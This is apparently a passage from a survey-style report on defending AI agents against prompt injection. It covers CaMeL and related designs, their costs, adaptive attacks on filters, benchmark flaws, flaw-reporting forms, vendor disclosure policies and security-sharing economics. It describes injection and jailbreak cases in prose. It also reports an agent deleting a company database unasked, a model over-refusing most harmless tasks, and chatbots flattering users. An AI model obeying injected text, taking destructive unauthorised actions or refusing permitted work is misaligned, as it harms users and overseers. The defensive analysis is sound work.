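With an approval step, the system shows the user any consequential action it is about to take and proceeds only if the user agrees. This could have stopped Dana's leak if she had read the recipient's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and cite older research on mental fatigue and on app privacy notices that people found annoying. If an assistant asks Dana about every calendar entry, she will probably be in the habit of clicking "yes" by the time a dangerous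 request arrives. Approval works better for rare actions, such as sending a confidential file outside the company.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable security guarantees with current language models. They propose limiting agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this rule to different degrees.

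| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | The content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
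| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first step, which still uses the request |

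The best-known version of code-then-execute is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe it similarly. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and add it to her calendar.

1. A planning model sees Dana's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of her email. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the date and creates a calendar entry.
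2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a second model that has no tools and can only return the date.
3. The interpreter labels the date as coming from the supplier's email. Anything calculated from the date keeps that label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

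If the email also contains an instruction to send out the price list, the instruction might fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends a file. The attacker could still make the assistant enter the wrong date, which is much less serious.

The same separation makes some ordinary requests difficult. If Dana tells her assistant to do whatever the supplier requests by email, the planning model must write a program without seeing the request. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem, where they had to add each tool's output format to the tool's description because the planning model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen.

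*CaMeLoT* describes CaMeL's policies as "temporally local", which suggests that they are poor at expressing rules about a sequence of actions. For example, an employer might want to block all outgoing mail for an hour after the assistant opens the price list, but a check on one tool call at a time doesn't naturally cover that.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Each agent in their test ran CaMeL correctly, but the system lost track of which text was untrusted when one agent passed work to another. They fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran its own copy and 0.0% with the fix. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these results cover its control of the program's steps but not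 of where data goes.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much usefulness was lost on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. They removed 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, which left 112. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their fix for teams of agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Models that are better at planning apparently have less trouble writing a program in advance.

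In *AgentSys* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, completed only 30% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with CaMeL, although no attacks succeeded. A developer who read only that result might decide against using CaMeL with a stronger model, even though task completion would drop far less.

CaMeL also uses more tokens and takes longer than an undefended agent. *CapLite* (2026), which covers small models, reports 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 with no defence. Of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL, 20 succeeded. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent, while agents with simple detectors took about as long as an undefended agent or less.

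Costs rise further for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL cost $5.40 in total for 17 tasks, and $18.37 with its most expensive extra check for tampering. The higher total is about a dollar per task, which may be acceptable for a bank transfer but is a lot for changing a font. Much of the cost without the check comes from planning, because the model has to write a long program that covers every screen it might encounter.

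The ranking of defences by overhead depends on whether it is measured in time or tokens. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, took 1.2 times as long as an undefended agent, while DRIFT, another system-level defence, took 7.3 times as long. But in *CapLite*, DRIFT used about the same number of tokens as an undefended agent, and Progent used more than twice as many. The two tests used different setups, which may explain part of the reversal. Developers should probably measure both time and tokens on their own system before choosing a defence.

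Defences against jailbreaks also add hidden overhead. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that SmoothLLM and LlamaGuard added the most overhead of the defences it tested, while short reminders in the prompt added much less. Energy use and delay rose with the amount of extra text a model produced.

Nearly all of these researchers had an interest in the result. *AgentSys*, *CapLite*, *Think Twice Before You Act* and Bhagwatkar and colleagues each introduce a new defence and conclude that it offers the best trade-off or stronger security than its rivals. These researchers had more reason to tune their own systems carefully than to tune CaMeL. The opposite concern applies to Peters-Gill and colleagues, because one of them, Ilia Shumailov, co-wrote the original CaMeL paper. The evidence that CaMeL stops most attacks is fairly strong because researchers proposing rival defences also found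 this, but the size of the performance loss is less certain.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A standard benchmark uses the same attacks on every defence, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and revise their attacks to get past it.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested PromptArmor, another team's filter, and their own Sanitizer on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They started with standard attacks, moved on to harder ones and finished with attacks that a language model revised ten times using feedback. The attack success rate rose from 8% with the standard attacks to 75.5% by the end against PromptArmor, and from 0% to 30% against Sanitizer.

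The paper's abstract nevertheless claims "perfect security" for their filters on four public benchmarks. That overstates the results even for the standard attacks, since the Sanitizer let through 16.3% of them on one of the four, Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this to how the benchmark counts successes, and they may be right. But a developer who installed the Sanitizer because of the abstract would overestimate its protection against a determined attacker.

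The score from an adaptive test also depends on how hard the testers tried. Ten revisions produced a 30% success rate, but the rate after a thousand is unknown. A record should therefore state the number of attempts as well as that the test was adaptive. Peters-Gill and colleagues add a similar warning to their perfect result for GPT-5.5, because large-scale adaptive testing elsewhere had found successful attacks on every leading model it covered.

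A filter has to recognise an attack, so new wording might get past it. In CaMeL, untrusted text can't add a step to the program however it is worded, which is the main argument for such designs. Developers still have to check which actions this guarantee covers, as the failure with several agents shows.

### Why most alarms can be false

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false, even if it does well in a test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, and a company receives a million emails a year, of which one in 10,000 is hostile. The detector would catch 95 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 10,000 harmless emails, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

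| | Emails | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 0.9%. In a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless emails, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, because there would be far fewer harmless emails for each hostile one.

If one email in 10,000 is hostile, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for even half the alarms to be correct. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that their Sanitizer caught 99.5% of attacks with no false alarms. Even if they had checked 1,000 harmless texts, the actual false alarm rate could be around 0.3%. At that rate, only about 3% of the Sanitizer's alarms would be correct.

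A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if each false alarm does little harm. If it deletes every email it flags, Dana's company loses 9,999 legitimate messages a year, some of them orders. If it only stops the assistant from sending attachments while handling a flagged email, most people would never notice the mistakes.

### How security scanners work

Scanners automate attacks on a model or application so that developers can find weaknesses before release. A scanner sends a large set of attack prompts, collects the responses and reports which attacks seem to have worked.

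The main open-source scanners differ in how they produce and score attacks. NVIDIA's garak pairs families of attack prompts with detectors that check the response for signs that the attack worked. Microsoft's PyRIT lets testers build multi-turn conversations in which one model writes the attacker's messages, another scores the replies, and the first then tries again. Promptfoo can generate tests from a description of the application, which could state, for example, that Dana's assistant must never send out the price list.

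Scoring is a weak point for all these tools because a program usually has to judge whether an attack worked. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 prompts and 20 succeed. Its scorer recognises 18 of them but also counts 3% of the failures, or about 29, as successes, so the scanner reports 47 successful attacks. A stricter scanner might find 15 of the real ones with two false reports. A buyer who compared the totals would prefer the first scanner, although its users would spend most of their time investigating false reports.

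To compare scanners fairly, testers would give each one the same version of the same application and the same number of attempts. They would plant known weaknesses to see which ones each scanner missed, check a sample of the responses by hand, and run each test several times.

OWASP describes its red-teaming taxonomy as a common language for classifying what testing products can do. It can help a buyer rule out a scanner that doesn't support agents, but the buyer would need an experiment to compare how many weaknesses the remaining scanners find.

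A clean scan means only that the prompts in that scan failed against that version of the application, so another set might still succeed. Scanners are probably most valuable for repeated checks, such as confirming that an update hasn't brought back an old problem.

### Problems with the benchmarks

Some benchmarks have had errors that substantially changed their results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that in a few AgentDojo tasks, the malicious text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill. No agent could complete those tasks, even if it ignored the attack. Another task failed any agent that sent an extra message, even if it had also sent the right one. After they fixed these problems, GPT-4o's share of completed tasks under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

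They found a worse problem in Agent Security Bench. The benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent could also get full marks on the benchmark's measure of useful work by calling every available tool.

InjecAgent, another common benchmark, combines 17 tools that a user might need with 62 attacker cases, which gives 1,054 tests. Kumar and colleagues compared these tests with the Agent Incident Registry to see which kinds of real failure they represent. The registry divides agents into 12 types of system, or "surfaces", and InjecAgent covers only three.

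| Type of system | InjecAgent tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace assistant | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agent | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agent | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine types | 0 | 0% |

Three out of 12 is a generous count, because Kumar and colleagues assigned InjecAgent's tests to these types according to the tools involved. InjecAgent runs every test in the same generic framework, so counting by framework would give only one type.

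All 1,054 InjecAgent tests are indirect prompt injections, so every one involves an attacker. The registry has 92 safety failures with no attacker, including cases where agents ran destructive commands or published something without being asked. An agent that passed every test could still delete a company's database, as Replit's agent reportedly did.

Testing for those failures would require a different kind of benchmark. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and how it recovers from problems. For example, testers could give a coding agent access to a copy of a live database, tell it not to make changes and then let an ordinary task go wrong. They could count how often the agent deletes something, with and without a technical lock.

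These gaps don't make InjecAgent a bad test of prompt injection, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues have other reasons for recommending against it. It doesn't measure whether an agent can still do useful work, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Its attacks are also now weak, since only 8.3% of the basic ones worked against an undefended GPT-4o.

### From the laboratory to a working product

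A benchmark fixes the number of attacks, but a company rarely knows how many it will face or how hard attackers will try. A defence with a 1% failure rate might hold for years at a small wholesaler and fail within a day at a bank that attracts thousands of attempts. A company can't convert test results into a yearly risk without that information, which incident records don't supply either.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo. They suspect that the model associated the environment with attacks and became overcautious. The refusals probably include runs with CaMeL, since Fable 5 completed 69% of the tasks without it. If they are right about the cause, the benchmark understates how useful the model would be in an office. It might also overstate how well the model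 resists attacks that don't look like a familiar test.

Real assistants often have features that a short test leaves out, such as months of stored messages, dozens of connected services and a model that the vendor updates without much warning. User behaviour is also hard to predict. A benchmark can check that an approval window appears before the assistant sends a file, but not how a tired or hurried user will respond to it.

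Companies can measure some of this themselves. Dana's employer could run a detector on its real email for a month without letting it block anything, then have someone check a sample of the alarms. This would give a realistic false alarm rate before the detector could block a customer's order, but it wouldn't show how many attacks the detector had missed.

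## Surveys of where and how flaws can be reported

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product may need to report it to several companies. In mid-2026 the security company LayerX disclosed a way to bypass the safeguards of AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, by making the model act as if it were playing a game. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reports that, according to LayerX, the companies have since fixed the problem. A user who noticed the same flaw in one browser would probably have told one company at most.

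One survey compares forms for reporting a flaw, and the other examines AI vendors' policies on which flaws they accept reports about.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems. The first four in the table accept reports only about one company's products, and the rest accept reports about any AI system.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports |
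|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| OpenAI's content report | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA, the American cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
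| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| AIAAIC Repository | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 | No |

Nine of the 12 reporting options have a route for making a flaw public, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. The OECD entry is a framework that some governments use internally and has no form open to the public, so a member of the public who finds a flaw has 11 options.

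The number of fields in a form is a crude measure of the effort of filling it in. MITRE's form has more than seven times as many fields as OpenAI's Bugcrowd form but covers fewer than twice as many kinds of information, and most of its fields are optional. One free-text box can also take longer to fill in than ten drop-down menus.

Longpre and colleagues identify five problems with these systems. The first is that people can't find them. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and fewer still knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The paper doesn't give a count for either group.

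Researchers who do find a form may not be able to tell whether it covers their flaw. Google, for example, defines four types of attack through prompts but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Organisations also classify harms differently, so a report written for one database is hard to fit into another's categories.

The third problem is that reports lack detail. Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people can use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A developer trying to reproduce a flaw needs to know which of these the reporter used, but most forms only have a field for the model's name. Dana might not even know the name of the model behind her email assistant.

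Coordination is the fourth problem, and probably the most serious for flaws that affect many models. The comparison lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme as having a process for sharing reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The figure of eight systems therefore counts stated processes. Recipients also told the researchers that they urgently need to know whether a finder has already gone public, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a question about this.

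Finally, some evidence is illegal to possess. A researcher who shows that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material could commit a crime by saving or sending the proof. According to the comparison, only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, offers guidance on this.

### One report, several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. The idea comes from Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which proposed a central body to pass standard reports to every affected organisation.

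Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. The team settled on a form with six required fields and up to 30 in total, which shows questions only when earlier answers make them relevant.

The paper includes a sample report about an attack that recovered part of the internal parameters of OpenAI models through ordinary queries. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the report and shows guidance on contacting the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the form treats the case as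 an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard that could lead to an incident.

The reporter then identifies the system and can add contact details. Later steps cover the flaw's effects, the people affected, the company policy it may violate, the evidence and any plan to publish. The sample also includes the access an attacker would need, because it involves possible malicious use. Reporters who don't know an answer can often choose "unknown".

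In the eighth and last step, the software turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format in which every answer has a label that other programs can interpret. The sample file includes these entries:

| Label | Answer |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Harm has already occurred | Yes |
| Malicious use is possible | Yes |
| Severity | High |
| How the flaw came to light | Testing |
| Timing of publication | Within 1 to 30 days |
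| Channels for disclosure | OpenAI and a general flaw database |

If the reporter only downloads the file, the server keeps no copy. Otherwise the software suggests recipients based on the answers, such as the model's developer, a coordinator and an incident database, and the reporter chooses among them, so one submission can replace several forms.

Reports in a standard format can still contain wrong answers. The sample report classifies the attack as a real-world incident in which harm occurred, although the attack was found through testing. That answer isn't plainly wrong, since OpenAI arguably was harmed by losing secrecy, but under the Agent Incident Registry's distinction the attack would probably count as a demonstration. A database that imported such files automatically would also import their doubtful labels.

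### How far FLARE-AI has got

FLARE-AI opened to the public as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could then deliver reports to only a few organisations. The automatic delivery that the paper describes, with a choice of dozens of recipients, was therefore still mostly planned.

One working reporting route leads to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs to ordinary software. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review the report, look for other products with the same weakness and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number. This part of the system is the most likely to help with shared flaws, because whoever finds a flaw in one product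 no longer has to work out who else has it.

Neither the university nor the launch post gives the number of reports received. Longpre and colleagues haven't measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and they leave both questions to future research. Security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. But the team had invited them to these sessions, so the sessions can't show whether people would fill in the form without an invitation.

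The American government may eventually provide a larger system. In June 2026 Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill that would require NIST to develop standards for flaw reports and keep a central database. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems, told him that such schemes can have trouble handling large numbers of reports, many of them minor.

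The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Apple limited the number of bug reports each researcher could submit after receiving many poor, AI-written ones. The limit then blocked an Italian company that had found a serious flaw in macOS. AI developers who make reports easier to send could have the same problem unless they also hire people to read them.

### What vendors' policies cover

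In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for a disclosure policy or security contact at each of 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists in nine categories of AI product. They searched bug-reporting platforms, the web and each company's own site.

The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% offered rewards for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. The researchers may have missed a channel at some of the 96, but they point out that a person with a flaw to report would probably miss it too.

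Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI security in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 48% did. Companies that build products on other people's models were less likely to mention it, even though people who report flaws will often encounter them first in those products.

Piao and colleagues extracted the passages about AI from the 48 policies and divided them into 422 units, each with a single idea. They drew up codes for things like accepted flaws, excluded flaws and reasons for exclusion. Two of them independently coded the same 100 units, and their agreement was 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One researcher then coded the rest. The coding was better checked than that of the Agent Incident Registry or OWASP's incident study, neither of which could measure agreement between independent coders.

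The policies contained 140 mentions of specific kinds of AI flaw. The table shows some of the most common.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
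| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors are most willing to accept flaws that they can describe in ordinary security terms, so the wording of a report matters. Dana's employer would probably do better to report that a stranger could obtain a confidential file through the assistant than that the assistant followed a stranger's instructions, although both describe the same event.

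The percentages are easy to misread because most policies don't mention these flaws. Three of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks (27%) were acceptances, but that is about 1% of the 264 companies. The other 99% do not necessarily refuse such reports. Piao and colleagues class 115 companies as "silent" because they have a channel but no stated position on AI flaws. One of these, the coding company Cursor, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that could have let an attacker run programs.

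The study's totals also differ slightly, though not enough to change the overall result. It describes 46 companies as taking a proactive approach to AI flaws and another seven as explicitly excluding them, which makes 53 with a stated position instead of 48.

### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Google's policy excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other vendors exclude AI flaws more generally because the behaviour is expected, has no measurable effect on security or can't be reproduced reliably. OpenAI argues that problems with a model's safety don't suit a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, because developers can't fix such problems individually.

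The argument about the user's own session makes sense if the aim is to protect other customers' accounts. It is weaker if the aim is to protect the public, since a criminal who gets malware from a chatbot will use it on somebody else. It is also weaker when the system is an agent that can act outside the conversation.

Jailbreaks are hard to fix and a researcher could produce endless variations, which is a good reason not to promise a reward for every one, but it doesn't justify giving researchers nowhere to report them. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, exclude AI flaws from their reward schemes but accept reports through a separate form or address. Anthropic has expanded its bug bounty to cover failures of its models' safeguards, though Longpre and colleagues note that the programme is open only to invited researchers.

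### Policies and recorded incidents

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 1,130 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database by December 2024. About 320 of these involved the companies whose policies mentioned AI. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of them and misinformation for 15%, yet only about 5% of all 264 vendors accept reports of such content problems. Vendors gave much more attention to stolen models and to inputs designed to make a model fail, which together made up less than a tenth of recorded incidents.

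This doesn't necessarily mean that vendors have their priorities wrong. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours a chatbot's embarrassing answer over a theft the company never noticed. Disclosure can also widen the gap, because if a researcher reports a flaw privately and the vendor fixes it in time, there is no incident to record.

Piao and colleagues also conclude that policies lagged behind events. The first mention of AI they found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI systems from its programme, whereas public reports of AI incidents go back to 2012. They consider the lag much shorter for flaws in language models, partly because they date a note on prompt injection by Asana, a maker of work-management software, to 2020. That date is doubtful, because the paper gives March in one place and June in another, and people only began to use the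 term "prompt injection" in 2022. If the note is more recent, vendors reacted more slowly to prompt injection than the study suggests.

### From a policy to an actual repair

Neither survey followed a report from submission to repair. Apple's limit and Cursor's fix show that a policy doesn't always predict how a company will handle a report, since a company with a public channel may turn a reporter away, and one whose policy doesn't mention AI may fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mention AI commit to response times, compared with 31% of the others, but they didn't check whether anyone kept these commitments.

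There is a little evidence of what vendors do in practice. Piao and colleagues cite a case in which Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson told several companies that hidden characters could disrupt their language software. The two researchers got little response, and most of the companies hadn't fixed the problem when they wrote up the case. That was in 2022, before most AI policies existed, so vendors may have improved since.

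The FLARE-AI consultation has a different weakness because it included only people willing to spend time on flaw reporting. Twelve of the 14 academics shared a university with at least one of the paper's authors. The participant list includes no ordinary users, although the form is meant for them too. People who found a flaw and did not report it are the ones who would need persuading to use a new form, but they are also the least likely to join a consultation about it.

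Researchers could measure behaviour more directly by reporting the same real flaw to a sample of vendors and recording who replied, who fixed it and how long each took. They could also test whether long forms put people off by randomly giving visitors to FLARE-AI a shorter or longer version and comparing how many finished. They would have to check the quality of the reports too, since a shorter form might attract more useless ones.

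### How much to publish

Someone who reports a flaw to the right companies still has to decide how much to tell everyone else. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre says that people who find flaws usually either email the developer privately and never hear of the flaw again, or post it on social media to shame the company. He considers neither a reliable way to get it fixed.

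One argument for publishing the details of a flaw is that others can then reproduce it. If a researcher writes only that an assistant "can leak data", nobody else can check the claim, test another product for the same flaw or confirm a repair. Publication also puts pressure on a vendor that would rather do nothing. It may be the only warning other vendors get, because developers rarely share reports with competitors.

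Pressure from disclosure seems to work on software vendors. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study of patch release times by Ashish Arora and colleagues as evidence that disclosure greatly speeds up patching. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before publication, and it can keep much of the pressure because the vendor knows that publication is coming. In one such case, WIRED reports, researchers found that GPT-3.5 could reveal personal information from its training data and worked with OpenAI to get the flaw fixed before announcing it.

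Evidence from software also supports restraint, because attackers read disclosures. The security company VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026, half of the flaws with a confirmed attack were first attacked within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier. This can't be half of all flaws, as Joos (2026) describes it in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, because he also reports that only about 1.3% are ever exploited. About 23% of the attacks came on or before the day of disclosure. Delaying publication wouldn't have helped where attackers already knew about the flaw.

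These findings may not carry over to language models. A software patch changes particular code, and a tester can check that the old attack no longer works, but a developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave many rewordings of it still working. A deadline can't produce a full repair that nobody knows how to make, though it might still get a vendor to limit what the model can do with its tools. Longpre and colleagues add that users of an online model often can't see which version they have, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether a flaw is gone or just didn't appear that day.

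When a company fixes a flaw in an online model, it can update the product for everybody at once instead of waiting for customers to install a patch. Developers of models that anyone can download can't recall the copies, so a published attack may keep working for as long as people use them.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to account for these differences. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is clearly undesirable, could soon lead to real harm and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait while the developer works on a fix. If other systems may have the same flaw, it may also tell their developers.

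Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice of behavioural flaws, such as a model flattering or manipulating its users. Keeping such a flaw quiet may protect nobody, because an attacker gains little from knowing that a chatbot flatters its users, while customers could use the information to choose a better one.

The hardest case is a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request and sometimes on many models. Transluce gives it as an example of a security vulnerability, but Google's view that complete prevention may be impossible suggests that it might not meet the requirement for a feasible fix. The 60-day limit might then expire while the attack still works. Transluce's exceptions let it withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can patch the affected models.

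It may also hold back some of the exact attack text so that an evaluator can use a few unpublished examples to check whether a repair covers the underlying flaw. A developer who sees every example can block only those examples and claim success.

Whoever finds a flaw doesn't always control when it is disclosed. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's plan for flaws that AI discovers, the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns first. That is reasonable when one team can make the repair. But if a flaw affects a dozen companies' models, each would want the others to stay quiet until its own product was fixed, and the slowest could delay the warning to everyone's customers.

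Most of the dispute concerns the exact text of an attack, which many readers don't need. A company using an email assistant needs to know which products are affected, what an attacker could gain and what to switch off. Developers need enough detail to reproduce the attack. FLARE-AI is designed to send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. But details sent to a dozen developers could leak from any of them. For a flaw that nobody can fix yet, it may be safer to first tell only a coordinator and the companies whose products are known to have it.

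## Why practitioners report failures or keep quiet

Writing up a failure takes time and can embarrass the company, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Economists who studied this problem in ordinary computer security more than 20 years ago concluded that companies would all be better off if they shared what they knew, but that each had reasons to hold back.

### Why companies free-ride

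Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each have one set of confidential data to protect. A breach costs a company a fixed amount, L. The company can spend money, x, to make a breach less likely, although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If its partner shares security information, a portion of the partner's spending, θ, protects the company too. That portion runs from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (full sharing), and the partner's own protection is unaffected. The first company chooses its spending to make this sum as small as possible:

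total cost = P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

P is the probability of a breach, so the first part is the expected loss and the second is the cost of protection.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a company as much as a dollar of its own spending. If each of two companies would spend 10 alone, and each shares half of what it learns, each can cut its spending to about 6.7, because the information it receives is worth half of the other's 6.7, or about 3.3. Both companies are then as safe as before and spend a third less.

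With other formulas for P, sharing can make breaches rarer or more common. In one of the paper's examples, a company with 100 at stake cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still gains overall because it saves 0.14 while its expected loss grows by less than 0.01. Its customers might be worse off if L leaves out their losses from a breach.

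All of this assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. When each company can choose how much to share, Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither shares anything. If the first company shares more, the second feels safer and spends less on its own security. The second then has less to pass back, so the first loses by sharing more. (The inequality printed for this result has the wrong sign, but the proof supports the conclusion stated in the text.) In this model, a company whose partner shares nothing is indifferent between sharing and keeping quiet, because the model leaves out the effort of writing a report. In practice, that effort would give the company a reason to keep quiet.

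Gordon and colleagues left the more obvious reasons for keeping quiet out of their model. They deliberately assumed that a company gains nothing when a competitor suffers a breach, and they didn't include embarrassment. The companies in the model still don't share. The paper cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified the sharing centre for its industry. Those results fit the model, although some of the companies surveyed may not have known whom to tell.

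Gordon and colleagues also worked out a remedy, in which the sharing organisation would charge each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. Each member would then have a reason to prevent the others' breaches. The organisation would need to know each member's potential losses and how each member's security spending affects its chance of a breach in order to set the subsidy, and nobody has those figures for AI agents.

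### When customers reward sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two competitors first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. When a company shares, news of a breach may leak and drive customers away. Sharing can also make customers more confident in the competitor, which now has better information. But a competitor with more demand can raise its price, which lets the company that shared raise its own.

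Under these conditions, both companies share some information. They share more when their products are close substitutes, because a price war would then hurt them most, and larger companies share more than smaller ones. Both still share less than would be best for society, and less than would maximise their joint profits. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour industry bodies that coordinate sharing, as long as members don't also use them to fix prices.

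The hopeful result depends heavily on how customers react. If sharing made customers less confident, the model's only symmetric outcome would be that companies share nothing. The finding that companies share some but not all information is also partly an assumption, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first bit of sharing gains more than it costs and the last bit costs more than it gains.

One of their examples is companies that sell security products, whose membership of a sharing group might well impress corporate customers. A similar benefit seems less likely for the wholesaler that employs Dana, the office worker in the invented example. Its customers care about prices and deliveries, and learning that its email assistant had leaked a price list would probably not make them more loyal. Neither paper tested its model on data, and both call for empirical studies.

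### A report that helps everyone except its author

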